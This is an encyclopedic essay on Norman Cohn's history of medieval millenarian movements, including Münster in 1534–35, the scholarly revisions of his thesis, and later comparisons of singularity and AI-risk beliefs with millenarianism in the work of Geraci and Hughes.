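# Norman Cohn's The Pursuit of the Millennium and the comparison of AI beliefs with millenarian movements

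## What Cohn argued in 1957

Millenarianism is the belief that a collective salvation is coming and will transform the world. The name comes from the Book of Revelation, in which Christ reigns on earth for a thousand years, the millennium, before the Last Judgment. "Chiliasm", from the Greek word for a thousand, means the same. Scholars now also use both words for movements outside Christianity. Critics of the technology industry have applied them to two beliefs about artificial intelligence. One is the hope for a singularity, a point at which machines that exceed human intelligence change the world faster than people can foresee. The other is the fear that such machines will kill or permanently disempower humanity.

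Much of the historical pattern behind the comparison of AI beliefs with millenarian movements comes from *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, by the British historian Norman Cohn (1957). The book traced a series of movements among the poor of northern and central Europe between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. Their members expected a perfect new world to arrive suddenly and were often ready to kill for it. Cohn argued that Nazism and Communism had revived the pattern. According to *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn*, Lamont's (2009) memoir for the British Academy, Cohn was a professor of French at the time and thought he was writing a monograph for a small readership. The book has never gone out of print.

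### The thousand years and the five conditions

In the twentieth chapter of Revelation, the martyrs beheaded for their faith come back to life and reign with Christ for a thousand years. The rest of the dead rise for judgment only afterwards, and a New Jerusalem comes down from heaven. Many early Christians took "the martyrs" to mean themselves and expected the kingdom within their own lifetimes. Early in the fifth century, St Augustine instead read Revelation as an allegory and taught that the millennium had begun with the birth of Christianity and that the Church already embodied it. His reading became orthodox doctrine, but the hope of an earthly kingdom persisted in popular religion.

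For his own purposes Cohn needed a wider definition, one that did not depend on a single chapter of the Bible. He set it out in the Introduction to the third edition, of 1970. Millenarian movements, on this definition, picture salvation as:

- collective: the faithful will enjoy it together, as a body;
- terrestrial: it will happen on this earth and not in a heaven elsewhere;
- imminent: it will come both soon and suddenly;
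- total: it will make life on earth perfect, where a reform would only improve it;
- miraculous: supernatural agencies will bring it about, or help to.

Cohn gave the same list in a 1962 essay, but its last adjective is "supernatural" rather than "miraculous", according to the summary in CDAMM, an online dictionary of apocalyptic and millenarian movements. The meaning is the same, since the 1970 text explains "miraculous" by reference to supernatural agencies. The words "or help to" matter more, because they include believers who take up weapons themselves and expect God to finish the job.

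Cohn's definition of millenarianism includes neither violence nor poverty. He counted the Franciscan Spirituals of the thirteenth century as millenarians, though they were ascetics from noble and merchant families who looked forward to an age of prayer. His book is about a narrower group, the "revolutionary millenarians" of the medieval poor, and his explanation of how movements arise applies only to them. A movement can therefore fit the definition without having arisen the way Cohn describes.

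### From prophecy to massacre

Cohn begins with prophecies that were already ancient when medieval people acted on them. Jews under foreign rule, and later Christians under Roman persecution, consoled themselves with prophecies in which God destroys the oppressor and gives the earth to the faithful. In the Book of Daniel, a ten-horned beast stands for the last evil empire. In Revelation the beast is Rome, and Christ leads an army against it. The Sibylline Oracles, prophecies that Jewish and then Christian authors wrote in the name of pagan prophetesses, added a second saviour, the Emperor of the Last Days. In the oldest version known to medieval Europe, from the fourth century, this emperor reigns for 112 or 120 years over an age of cheap oil, wine and corn. He kills any heathens who refuse baptism, and at the end he lays down his crown at Jerusalem. Then Antichrist, God's last and greatest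 enemy, begins his short reign. In a seventh-century version, the emperor wakes from a sleep that everyone had taken for death.

Cohn thought these oracles were probably the most influential writings in medieval Europe after the Bible and the works of the Church Fathers. They were also very hard to refute, because each generation could identify its own king as the Last Emperor. When he died without fulfilling the prophecies, people decided he had only been a forerunner and kept waiting.

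Such prophecies circulated for a thousand years, mostly without starting revolts, so Cohn had to explain why people acted on them in some places and not in others. Poverty alone could not explain this, since most medieval peasants were poor, and many were serfs, but they seldom followed a messiah. Custom fixed what they owed their lord, they had the support of a large family, and the village worked its fields together. The outbreaks clustered in areas where the population had outgrown the land, industry was drawing people into towns, and the gap between rich and poor was widening. They occurred between the Somme and the Rhine from the late eleventh century, later in southern and central Germany, and later still in Holland and Westphalia. A weaver who made cloth for export could lose his living to a distant war, and in a Flemish town of 20,000 to 50,000 people he could become destitute in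 a way that was hardly possible in a village of two hundred.

Cohn called this group the "rootless poor": journeymen, unskilled labourers, landless peasants and beggars. Their defining feature was that they had no assured place in society, with no effective guild or kinship group to fall back on, so disasters hit them harder than they hit other people. Floods, droughts and famines struck north-eastern France and western Germany almost without a break in the decade before the First Crusade of 1096, and from 1089 there was plague as well. The Black Death of the 1340s set off the largest wave of excitement.

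The *propheta*, Cohn's word for the self-appointed prophet or messiah who leads a millenarian movement, emerged in this situation. He was rarely a labourer and most often a former priest or monk who had immersed himself in prophecy long before he thought of seeking followers among the poor. He offered them a mission on which the fate of the world depended, and with it a sense of enormous importance. Cohn allowed that some of these leaders were impostors but thought that most sincerely believed they were gods or vessels of God. Baghos, in *Nuancing the 'Millennium' in the Writings of Norman Cohn*, sums them up more simply as charismatic charlatans who exploited an anxious public.

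Cohn argued that the killing followed from the prophecy, because if the earth had to be clean before the kingdom could come, whoever stood in the way was an agent of Antichrist. In the spring of 1096 bands of poor crusaders, stirred up by popular preachers, attacked the Jews of the Rhineland cities. They killed some at once and drove others to suicide. About eight hundred Jews died at Worms and more than a thousand at Mainz, and Cohn gives an estimate of four to eight thousand deaths for May and June. He argued that greed cannot explain the massacres. The crusaders looted, but a Jew who accepted baptism could keep life and property, and the image of the demonic Jew was older than the Jewish moneylender. Later movements saw the clergy and the rich as agents of Antichrist too.

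Cohn traced the pattern through several movements. The Tafurs, barefoot vagabonds on the First Crusade who fought with clubs and hoes, believed that God had chosen them to take Jerusalem because they were poor; Cohn's account of them mixes chronicle with legend. The flagellants, who whipped themselves in public processions, appeared in 1260 and again with the Black Death, and Cohn saw them as an elite of redeemers who took suffering on themselves. Extremists among the Taborites, the radical wing of the Hussite revolution in Bohemia, tried around 1420 to found a society without private property. Thomas Müntzer, a German preacher, joined a peasant army at Frankenhausen in May 1525 and, by an account Cohn found plausible, promised to catch the enemy's cannonballs in his sleeves. The princes' troops killed some 5,000 people.

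Cohn made clear that most of the rebels around Müntzer and the Taborites had limited, practical aims. In his account, the millenarians were a fringe who tried to turn other people's revolt into the apocalyptic last battle.

The comparison with settled peasants is the strongest part of Cohn's argument because it shows that people of similar poverty acted differently. His evidence about who the followers were is weaker. For Tanchelm, who preached at Antwerp around 1112, Cohn inferred a following of poor fishermen and peasants largely from where Tanchelm started, though the sources also describe women throwing their necklaces and earrings into his collection boxes. Hostile clerics wrote most of the surviving testimony. Cohn checked their accounts against one another and, where he could, against the prophets' own writings, but his confidence in some of his conclusions, especially about the heresy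 of the Free Spirit, later drew strong objections.

### Münster, 1534–35

The book's fullest case is Münster, a town in north-west Germany where one of these movements took power. Münster had about 10,000 inhabitants and belonged to a prince-bishop. The town's craftsmen resented the clergy for paying almost no tax and for competing with them. In 1529 plague and a failed harvest struck the region, and within a year the price of rye had almost tripled. From 1531 a young chaplain, Bernt Rothmann, led a Lutheran movement with the support of the guilds and of a rich cloth merchant, Bernt Knipperdollinck. Early in 1533 the bishop had to recognise Münster as a Lutheran town.

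Then the Anabaptists arrived, Protestants who rebaptised adults to mark their separation from a corrupt world. Most were peaceful, but the authorities had killed thousands of them, and many saw the persecution as a sign of the last days. The Anabaptist preacher Melchior Hoffmann had announced that the millennium would begin in 1533, and his followers brought this prediction to Münster. Hoffmann told people to wait quietly, but after the authorities in Strasbourg imprisoned him, a baker from Haarlem named Jan Matthys took over as prophet and taught that the righteous must take up arms to prepare the way.

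Rothmann had meanwhile joined the Anabaptists, and by October 1533 he was preaching that true Christians should own everything in common. Homeless and indebted people came in from Holland and Frisia. In the first days of 1534 envoys from Matthys reached the town, and within a week they and the local preachers had reportedly baptised 1,400 adults. A second pair of envoys followed, including Jan Bockelson, a failed merchant and amateur actor of twenty-five, better known as John of Leiden.

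On 8 February Bockelson and Knipperdollinck ran through the streets calling on everyone to repent, and armed Anabaptists occupied the town hall. On 23 February their party won the council election. They sent out word that the rest of the earth would perish before Easter and that only Münster would survive, as the New Jerusalem. Matthys, who had now arrived, wanted to execute every remaining Lutheran and Catholic. Knipperdollinck objected that this would turn the outside world against them, so on 27 February armed bands instead drove the unbelievers out into a snowstorm without money or food. The bishop's siege began the next day.

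Matthys confiscated the property of those who had left and appointed seven deacons to distribute it to the poor. When a blacksmith spoke against him, Matthys stabbed and then shot the man in front of the assembled town. For two months the preachers pressed people, under threat of death, to surrender their money, until private money had effectively disappeared. In mid-March Matthys banned every book except the Bible. Cohn rejected some historians' explanation of the town's communism as rationing under siege. The dates support him, since Rothmann was preaching common ownership months before the siege began.

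At Easter Matthys attacked the besiegers with a handful of men, believing that God had ordered him to, and was cut to pieces. Bockelson took his place. In May he ran naked through the town, fell silent for three days, and then announced that God had given Münster a new constitution, under which he and twelve elders replaced the council. The new legal code punished lying, avarice and quarrelling with death, as well as murder and theft. Next he introduced polygamy, in a town where women of marriageable age outnumbered men by at least three to one, and he took fifteen wives himself. Some citizens rose against him, and he had about fifty of them put to death.

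At the end of August the defenders repelled a major assault so thoroughly that the bishop's mercenaries deserted him. Cohn thought a sortie then might have captured the bishop's camp. Bockelson used the victory to have himself proclaimed king of the whole world. He wore a gold emblem of the globe pierced by two swords and kept a court of some two hundred people, while his men carried off 83 wagonloads of "surplus" clothing and bedding from everyone else. Rothmann set out the theory in two pamphlets, printed in October and December. He wrote that history had passed through ages of sin and persecution and that the third age was one of vengeance, in which the Saints must kill everyone without the Anabaptist sign before Christ would return. These pamphlets are important to Cohn's case because they come from the movement itself rather than from its enemies.

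The blockade was complete from January 1535, and by April people were eating grass, old shoes and the dead. Bockelson promised deliverance by Easter and said he should be burnt in the market-place if it did not come. When Easter passed, he said he had meant a spiritual deliverance. In May he let the starving leave. The besiegers killed the able-bodied men and kept the others for five weeks in the open ground before the walls. Two men then escaped and pointed out weak places in the defences. The bishop's army broke in on the night of 24 June, and its soldiers spent several days killing the surviving Anabaptists. In January 1536 executioners tortured Bockelson to death with red-hot irons and hung his body from a church tower in a cage that is still there.

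Münster mostly fits Cohn's scheme. It had the disaster, the inherited prophecies, the leader from outside and the insecure workers, many of them from the Dutch cloth districts. But the movement also won over nuns, prosperous women and rich men who cancelled the debts owed to them, and it could hardly have taken the town without Knipperdollinck and the guilds. Cohn's account of the rootless poor explains the immigrants, from whom Bockelson recruited his bodyguard, better than it explains the citizens who first let the prophets in.

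### Nazism, Communism and three editions

Cohn had trained in French and German but became a historian because of the war. As an intelligence officer he went to Vienna, where he interrogated members of the SS and secretly listened to prisoners talking among themselves. He also read much Nazi ideology there and met refugees who had fled the Red Army. He concluded that many of the crimes of totalitarian regimes "would not have occurred without a large measure of ideological fanaticism", as he put it in a late memoir quoted by CDAMM. His wife, Vera Broido, came from a family of leading Mensheviks, the socialists whom Lenin's party had defeated, and her mother had disappeared into Soviet prisons. Through her, Cohn also had a link to the journalist Frederick Voigt, who had argued in 1938 that Communism and National Socialism were both secularised millenarianism.

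The modern parallel was already circulating before Cohn began his ten years of research, and he seems to have gone to the Middle Ages looking for precursors of something he had met in Vienna. The parallel may still be right, but he did not discover the medieval evidence independently of it.

The Nazis promised a master race and the Communists a classless society. In Lamont's account of Cohn's view, both believed that eliminating certain categories of people could transform the world. The Nazis targeted the Jews, and the Communists the bourgeoisie. Both expressed this belief in scientific language, where the medieval prophets had used scripture. The Nazis drew on biology, and the Communists on theories of history and society. In the 1957 conclusion, Cohn also diagnosed a "paranoiac delusion" common to the medieval crowds and the followers of Hitler and Lenin. According to CDAMM, its signs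 included faith in a chosen group certain to triumph, belief in an enemy with immense powers, and a refusal to accept the limits of human nature. Late in life, however, Cohn decided that psychoanalysis could not explain social phenomena.

Cohn's case is stronger for Nazism than for Communism. For Nazism he claimed a line of descent, because the medieval image of the Jew as a servant of Satan survived into the modern myth of a Jewish world conspiracy. He documented that survival in *Warrant for Genocide* (1967). For Communism he mostly claimed a likeness. He could point to Friedrich Engels's admiration for Müntzer, who had died three centuries earlier, but that admiration does not necessarily mean Engels inherited Müntzer's beliefs. The book's apparent equation of the two ideologies gave the most offence when it came out.

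Cohn revised his argument in later editions. In the second, in 1961, he gave more weight to the resemblance between Lenin's ideas and those of the Taborite preacher Martin Húska. For the third, in 1970, he rewrote the Introduction and Conclusion, added a chapter on religious dissent and incorporated new research on the Free Spirit and the Taborites. He also shortened his discussion of the modern parallel, which he still thought valid but wanted to state more clearly. He argued that the idea of a final struggle and a perfect world appealed only to dislocated populations in poor countries and to a fringe of students, intellectuals and young or unemployed workers in rich ones, while industrial workers with trade unions wanted practical gains and mostly got them. He also saw the use of psychedelic drugs as a modern form of medieval mysticism.

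In the Introduction to the 1970 text, Cohn lists supernatural help as one of the five marks of a millenarian movement. On the last page of the Conclusion, he writes that revolutionary millenarianism is "with us still", stripped of its "original supernatural sanction". He did not resolve the conflict between these passages. By his list, a secular movement can meet at most four of the five conditions, so either supernatural help is not essential, or Nazism and Communism resemble millenarian movements without being examples of them.

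## How historians revised the thesis and widened the concept

Cohn left it unclear whether a secular movement could be millenarian, and later scholars dealt with this by changing the definition. Other historians reexamined his sources and found the most fault with his account of a heresy called the Free Spirit.

### The Free Spirit and the Ranters

The Brethren of the Free Spirit were mystics of the later Middle Ages. Churchmen accused them of teaching that a soul united with God could no longer sin, and of practising free love on that basis. Cohn largely believed the accusers. The Brethren are the "mystical anarchists" in the subtitle of his 1970 edition.

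Lerner (1972), in *The Heresy of the Free Spirit in the Later Middle Ages*, found a range of beliefs where earlier historians had seen an organised sect, and he doubted that the Brethren had practised free love at all. He also accused Cohn of quoting a source out of context. According to Lamont, Cohn had cited a fourteenth-century text in which a confessor expects a woman named Catherine to live in total freedom because she has become one with God. Cohn left out her reply that she will keep to the example of Jesus Christ, which Lerner said "could almost have been written to confute him".

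Cohn praised Lerner's book as the most thorough survey of the field but called this scepticism "excessive", because of what he thought he knew about the Ranters. These were English religious radicals of around 1650 whose enemies accused them of drunkenness, swearing and sexual licence. Cohn had reprinted some of their writings in an appendix. He argued that the Free Spirit and the Ranters resembled each other so closely that nobody could doubt the existence of either. He admitted that his confidence in the medieval sources might have been "rash" without the Ranters.

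That argument depends on the two sets of reports being independent, which J. C. Davis disputed in *Fear, Myth and History* (1986). "There was no Ranter movement, no Ranter sect, no Ranter theology," he wrote, a line Smith (2009) quotes at the head of *The Ranters Routed?*. Davis thought hostile writers were accusing "Ranters" of the same reversals of decent behaviour that religious opponents habitually attributed to one another. E. P. Thompson set out Davis's case in a review of the book for the London Review of Books. The supposed leaders disagreed about doctrine, denied being Ranters or quickly recanted. Laurence Clarkson did write that people had called him the "Captain of the Rant", but by then he had joined another sect, the Muggletonians, and a wicked past would have made his new convictions more striking.

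Davis also re-examined two of Cohn's main witnesses. One was Thomas Edwards, a Presbyterian minister whose *Gangraena* (1646) denounced the sects. Edwards had invited correspondents to send him stories of outrageous behaviour and passed on whatever arrived, though Cohn saw no reason to doubt his accuracy. The other was the Puritan minister Richard Baxter, a more careful man. Baxter later worried that he could not remember ever meeting a Ranter, and in 1682 he scoffed at the weight he had once given to "the absurd Speeches of a few ignorant soldiers".

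Cohn's later work supports Davis. In *Europe's Inner Demons* (1975), he traced accusations of orgies and child-eating from second-century Christians through medieval heretics to witches, and treated the charges as fantasies of the accusers. By that standard, the fact that people said the same things about the Brethren and the Ranters is weak evidence about either group.

Davis may have gone too far. Thompson was not persuaded, and *Past & Present* was still printing replies in *Fear, Myth and Furore* (1993). Cohn had better evidence for the doctrine of the Free Spirit than for the conduct of its followers. In the foreword to his revised edition, he cited Marguerite Porete's *The Mirror of Simple Souls*, which the scholar Romana Guarnieri had identified and edited, as a basic text of the Free Spirit. A mystical treatise can be evidence that somebody held such ideas, but not that anybody lived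 by them. The dispute does not affect the chapter on Münster, for which Cohn had the movement's own pamphlets.

### Who believed, and why

Cohn's social explanation also needed correcting. Raedts reread the book some forty years after it came out and, in *De Bijbel als breekijzer* ("The Bible as a Crowbar"), listed what research had changed. Millenarian movements arose in the old countryside as well as in the growing towns, and settled townspeople joined them alongside the poor. Few historians still thought that the First Crusade was a millenarian movement, or that Tanchelm of Antwerp was the messianic leader Cohn took him for. Revolutionary millenarianism began in the thirteenth century, perhaps only in the fourteenth. If so, the first two centuries Cohn covers were not part of its history, and the Rhineland massacres of 1096 need another explanation.

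Historians have also revised the picture of the prophets. The medievalist Bernard McGinn, whom Svenungsson quotes at length in *Millenarianism*, concluded that the people who spread such prophecies were mostly well-educated and well-placed clerics, such as court officials and scribes. They wrote to support the existing order as often as to overthrow it. Sylvia Thrupp, who edited *Millennial Dreams in Action* (1962), a collection by historians and anthropologists, had earlier complained that scholars concentrated too heavily on the dramatic movements that alarmed the authorities.

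Lamont's examples from England support her argument. John Foxe, the Protestant historian of the martyrs, dated the millennium from Constantine, the first Christian emperor, which put it in the past and made it a compliment to Christian monarchs. Baxter studied Revelation in prison in 1686 and came to a similar view. Cohn knew that millenarian ideas could favor monarchs, since the prophecy of the Last Emperor is about one, but readers remember the rebels he wrote about.

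The hardest case for any theory based on poverty is the seventeenth-century movement in which much of the Jewish world accepted Sabbatai Zevi, a mystic from Smyrna, as the Messiah. Historians had assumed that the massacres of Jews in Poland shortly before explained his success. In the encyclopedia article *Millenarism*, the sociologist Talmon (1968) pointed out that the movement was no stronger in the communities that had suffered most, and that rich merchants offered Zevi their fortunes. The believing communities shared the teaching of the Kabbalist Isaac Luria, which had already led them to expect redemption soon. Talmon still thought that deprivation lay behind most movements, but she found that frustrated expectations often mattered more than hardship itself, and that ideas had some influence of their own.

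Cohn's critics on the left accepted much of his material but objected to his interpretation of it. The historian Christopher Hill called the work a "black reactionary book, but full of fascinating material" in a 1957 letter to A. L. Morton, a fellow Marxist. Morton thought Cohn had used his evidence to attack Communism and had ignored the differences between medieval and modern conditions.

Eric Hobsbawm offered the best-known alternative in *Primitive Rebels* (1959), where he studied peasant millenarians in southern Europe. He saw them as people with a real grievance against landlords and tax collectors but no political organisation through which to pursue it. They imagined a world without exploitation, and socialist and communist parties later absorbed or replaced that hope. In *Society of the Spectacle*, Debord (1967) reversed Cohn's argument that modern revolutionaries were carrying on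 an irrational religious passion. He argued that the medieval millenarians were already fighting a class struggle and had only religious language to describe it.

Talmon attributed part of this quarrel to politics and much of the rest to the choice of cases. Scholars who admired millenarian movements had mostly studied rising groups, whose hopes fed into later nationalist or socialist parties. Those who saw collective madness had mostly studied groups with no chance of winning, which included most medieval movements. This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it is too lenient on both sides, because each judged medieval people by what happened centuries later.

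Cohn eventually abandoned his psychoanalytic explanation of the madness he saw in these movements. Hill and Debord had both criticised his psychoanalytic speculations. In a 1967 review of *Warrant for Genocide*, the historian Hugh Trevor-Roper objected that Cohn's Oedipal theory of antisemitism could apply only to Christians, and asked why there had also been pogroms in Muslim countries. According to CDAMM, Cohn dropped that book's final chapter, "A Case-study in Collective Psychopathology", from editions after 1980. He removed similar passages elsewhere after he lost faith in the approach. A critic who calls a modern movement paranoid on Cohn's authority is therefore relying on a part of his explanation that he rejected.

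### From religious movements to secular ones

While historians argued over the medieval cases, sociologists and scholars of religion were widening the term "millenarian". Talmon defined millenarian movements as religious movements that expect "imminent, total, ultimate, this-worldly, collective salvation". Four of her five adjectives match Cohn's, but she replaced "miraculous" with "ultimate", meaning that the new age will be final and irrevocable. That change could have made room for secular movements, but she kept the word "religious" and wrote that all such movements expect the change to come somehow by divine intervention. She attributed to secular revolutionaries only a "semireligious character" and a strong likeness to millenarians.

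Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of new religious movements, widened the concept further in *The Oxford Handbook of Millennialism* (2011). She dropped the requirement that salvation happen on earth, because many believers expect it in heaven or in some mixture of the two. She also observed, in a passage quoted in CDAMM's *Millenarianism in Ancient Judaism*, that a number of movements "do not rely on a supernatural or divine agent". Her standard example is a group that expects rescue by extraterrestrials. Such beings are superhuman but not supernatural, and the same could be said of a machine more intelligent than its makers.

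Wessinger also divided the field by what believers expect and what they think they can do about it, as CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021) sets out:

- Catastrophic millennialists expect the present order to be destroyed before a better one can replace it.
- Progressive millennialists think that people can bring the new age about by working for it, usually under divine guidance.
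- Avertive millennialists believe that a catastrophe is coming but that the right human response can still prevent it.
- Nativist millennialists, often under colonial rule, want to expel the foreigner and restore an idealised past.

The types overlap in practice. CenSAMM, the research centre that publishes the dictionary, extends the concept beyond extraterrestrials to political groups, especially those that draw on religious themes without saying so.

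A belief with no supernatural agent can be millenarian only in the wider sense. Calling a group millenarian in that sense is also less informative. Cohn's revolutionary millenarians shared a social setting, a type of leader and a tendency to massacre. Wessinger's wider category includes people who wait peacefully for heaven, so membership in it gives no reason to expect violence.

John Gray's *Black Mass* (2007) uses the concept so widely that it covers most people who have thought politics could make the world much better. Gray, a political philosopher then at the London School of Economics, drew on Cohn and retold the story of John of Leiden. Like Cohn, he derived Nazism and Communism from medieval millenarianism, but he also argued that the whole Enlightenment belief in progress had the same source. On his account, millenarian thinking had infected even classical liberalism, and he applied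 the analysis to Margaret Thatcher's government and the neoconservatives around George W. Bush.

Svenungsson places Gray in a line of writers who explain modern politics as secularised theology. The standard objection to all of them comes from the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg. He accepted that modern ideas of emancipation resemble medieval ideas of redemption, but denied that the resemblance proves that one came from the other. In his view, modern thinkers may have inherited the old questions and given new answers.

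The usual test case is Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who divided history into three ages, of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. Cohn linked him both to Marx's stages of history and to the Third Reich. Specialists reply that Joachim wanted a Church modelled on monastic life and did not plan to overthrow anyone. Matthias Riedl, one of those specialists, has since argued that part of the connection holds. In his account, radical Franciscans turned Joachim's peaceful third age into an uprising of the poor, the idea reached Thomas Müntzer, and Engels and other Marxists then claimed both Joachim and Müntzer as forerunners. Most of these later admirers had not read Joachim, so the modern part of the link is largely one they claimed in retrospect.

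### The label as a political weapon

James Crossley, a historian of religion at CenSAMM, asks what purpose the label "apocalyptic" serves for the people who use it. In *Is Everything We Don't Like "Apocalyptic?"*, Crossley (2024) argues that scholarship in Cohn's line treats apocalyptic belief as a recurring irrational threat, almost independent of historical context. He cites the terrorism scholar Jeffrey Kaplan, whose analysis can group first-century Jewish assassins, medieval rebels and the American far right under a single heading. Journalists and public intellectuals have applied Cohn's ideas to Islamic State, the QAnon conspiracy theory and the climate protesters of Extinction Rebellion. In Britain, commentators and rival politicians described the Labour left under Jeremy Corbyn as a "cult" with apocalyptic tendencies.

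Crossley argues that the habit serves liberals in particular. If violence comes from fanatics driven by a myth, nobody needs to ask about material conditions or the violence of liberal states. He calls this a "liberal myth of innocence" and traces it to the Cold War, when Cohn assumed that liberalism and social democracy were the sane alternative.

The charge fits Cohn's successors better than Cohn, who tied the outbreaks to particular social conditions. Crossley also leaves aside "the rights or wrongs" of Cohn's analysis, and a label used unfairly may still be accurate in some cases. But his examples show that people can call their opponents apocalyptic instead of answering them, and that this tactic works equally well against conspiracy theorists and people worried about the climate.

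Raedts thought that Cohn's central claim, that millenarian movements arise where rapid social change has left people disoriented, had survived the corrections. But this is only a tendency. Talmon found that no single condition correlated well with outbreaks, and that places where every condition was present often produced no movement. Much depended on whether a persuasive leader happened to appear, and on whether the authorities responded with reform, effective repression or neither.

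## The singularity compared with the millennium

When scholars of religion began to compare beliefs about AI with the millennium, they wrote mostly about hope and took most of their evidence from Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, published *Mind Children* in 1988 and *Robot* in 1999. Kurzweil, an American inventor, brought similar ideas to a much larger readership in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

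### The futures of Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec expected intelligent machines to give people a life of ease at first, a "comfortable tribalism". Later, people would upload their minds by having a computer copy the pattern of their brains and run it as software. Machines and uploaded people would then spread through space and turn matter into computing equipment, which Moravec called the Mind Fire. He did not promise this to everybody, and warned in *Robot* that a faster neighbour might eat anyone who stayed too long on "slow Earth" and reuse the materials.

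Kurzweil started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. He treated it as one case of a broader "Law of Accelerating Returns" and argued that genetics, miniaturisation and telecommunications were speeding up in the same way. According to Susannah Crockford's summary in CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2021), he predicted that by about 2045 AI would be improving itself exponentially and humans would merge with it. Intelligence would then spread until the whole universe was intelligent.

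The best-known gibe about the singularity is that it is "the Rapture of the Nerds". In the Rapture, as many American evangelicals expect it, God lifts the faithful out of the world before the disasters of the last days. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity "the Rapture for nerds", and Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds* in 2012. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, the sociologist Hughes (2012) used the phrase for the singularitarians' expectation that they would be among the lucky ones. The joke has a basis in the forecast, since people who took up life extension early might survive until uploading became possible, while others would die too soon. Kurzweil joined in the joke with a photograph in *The Singularity Is Near* of himself as a street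 prophet, holding a sign with the book's title.

### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, worked the joke out as a scholarly argument. Geraci (2008), in *Apocalyptic AI*, identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular books on robotics: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live in it. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, added a dualism that underlies all three. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, had already set out the evidence for each:

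- Dualism: the authors separate mind from body and value only the mind. Ancient apocalypses divide the world between good and evil.
- Alienation: people learn slowly, forget quickly and die. For Moravec, the worst thing about a death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".
- A new world: minds will live in cyberspace, and computation will spread through the cosmos. Kurzweil calls this the universe's awakening.
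- New bodies: uploaded people will be immortal because they can make copies of themselves. Kurzweil writes that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine". Both authors also expect to resurrect the dead as detailed simulations, which they count as the same people because they think identity lies in the pattern of the brain.

Geraci found two further parallels. The apocalyptic writers thought God had fixed the course of history in advance, and Moravec and Kurzweil say that evolution makes the outcome inevitable. In Revelation, the thousand-year kingdom comes before the New Jerusalem, and in Moravec's account, people live an easy life among the robots before biological life ends.

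The likeness is real, but Geraci also made a causal claim, that belief in transcendent machines and uploading was "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His best support is a contrast with Japan, where Buddhist and Shinto ideas let people treat a robot as part of the sacred order and popular books on robotics do not promise an apocalypse. But two cultures are a small sample, and they differ in much besides religion. Geraci conceded that nobody could have predicted uploading from a study of ancient Christianity. Blumenberg's objection to theories of secularisation also applies, since people who fear death may arrive at similar hopes without inheriting them.

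The pattern also fits Moravec and Kurzweil better than some other authors Geraci groups with them. The engineer Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies, and David Levy did not say clearly whether people would upload their minds.

Geraci's claims about influence were better supported. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 percent had read at least one of these books, though he recruited through hobby websites and so probably reached the keenest readers. Google helped pay for Kurzweil's Singularity University, which opened on a NASA campus and drew more than 1,200 applicants for 40 places on its first graduate programme. A 2007 report by a committee of the US Congress discussed the singularity and cited Kurzweil. Scholars and critics still use Geraci's account. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) quotes it to describe the same dream of escaping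 the body.

### Hughes on millennial bias

Hughes was part of the transhumanist movement and argued for a left-wing version of it. In 2005 he co-founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He set out his typology in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), where he focused less on where the beliefs came from than on how they distort people's judgement of risk.

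He began with three positions in Christian theology and found a Marxist version of each. Premillennialists expect the world to get worse until Christ returns, and mostly think they cannot change the timing. Some classical Marxists waited in much the same way for capitalism to destroy itself. Amillennialists, following Augustine, believe the millennium is already under way, and foreign admirers of Stalin and Mao saw the Soviet Union and China in a similar way. Postmillennialists think people must build the kingdom themselves, and Leninists gave that job to a revolutionary vanguard.

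Hughes did not assign one bias to each theological position. He derived four biases from two questions, whether a believer expects a good or a bad end and what the believer thinks people can do about it. He also gave cases in which the same attitude would be reasonable:

| Bias | The error | Where the attitude would be reasonable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Utopian | Expecting too good an outcome | Optimism as the Cold War ended in 1989–91 |
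| Apocalyptic | Expecting too bad an outcome | Fear during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 |
| Fatalist | Thinking that nothing people do will matter | A burst of gamma rays from colliding stars |
| Messianic | Thinking that one person, group or project has a unique role | The careers of Gandhi or Einstein |

He recommended a "historically informed cognitive therapy", in which people who think about catastrophe check whether they have ignored other explanations or outcomes. He thought all four biases lead people to underrate politics, so he wanted them always to ask how public policy could change the result. He warned against dividing the world into believers and enemies, and preferred regulating a whole field of technology to singling out particular scientists or firms.

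Hughes did not want to get rid of millennial feeling altogether. In the late 1990s, programmers rewrote old software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on 1 January 2000. The work cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and the day passed with little disruption. Hughes thought apocalyptic anxiety had helped to get this done, though he acknowledged a continuing dispute about how much of the work was necessary.

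The chapter gives examples of these biases but no measurements. The research Hughes cites on culture and risk perception mostly concerns handguns, nuclear power and similar hazards, so the four biases are better treated as a checklist than as a finding about singularitarians.

In his 2012 history, Hughes traced the "techno-millennial imagination" back to Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1626), in which scientists work to prolong life and restore youth. Condorcet and William Godwin expected reason to conquer death. In the 1920s the British scientists J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal imagined people choosing their genes and living in space in part-mechanical bodies. Hughes argued that the Enlightenment redirected wishes that people had expressed through religion and magic. But he also found those wishes in the Epic of Gilgamesh and in Buddhist scripture, which weakens the case for tracing Kurzweil's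 version to Christianity in particular.

The article was also part of a quarrel among transhumanists. Hughes wrote that libertarians and singularitarians had pushed the left off the board of the World Transhumanist Association in 2009. He called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, headed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the "messianic" version of the belief and accused it of magical thinking. He said he had made this case in 2008, but his chapter from that year describes the messianic type without naming the institute.

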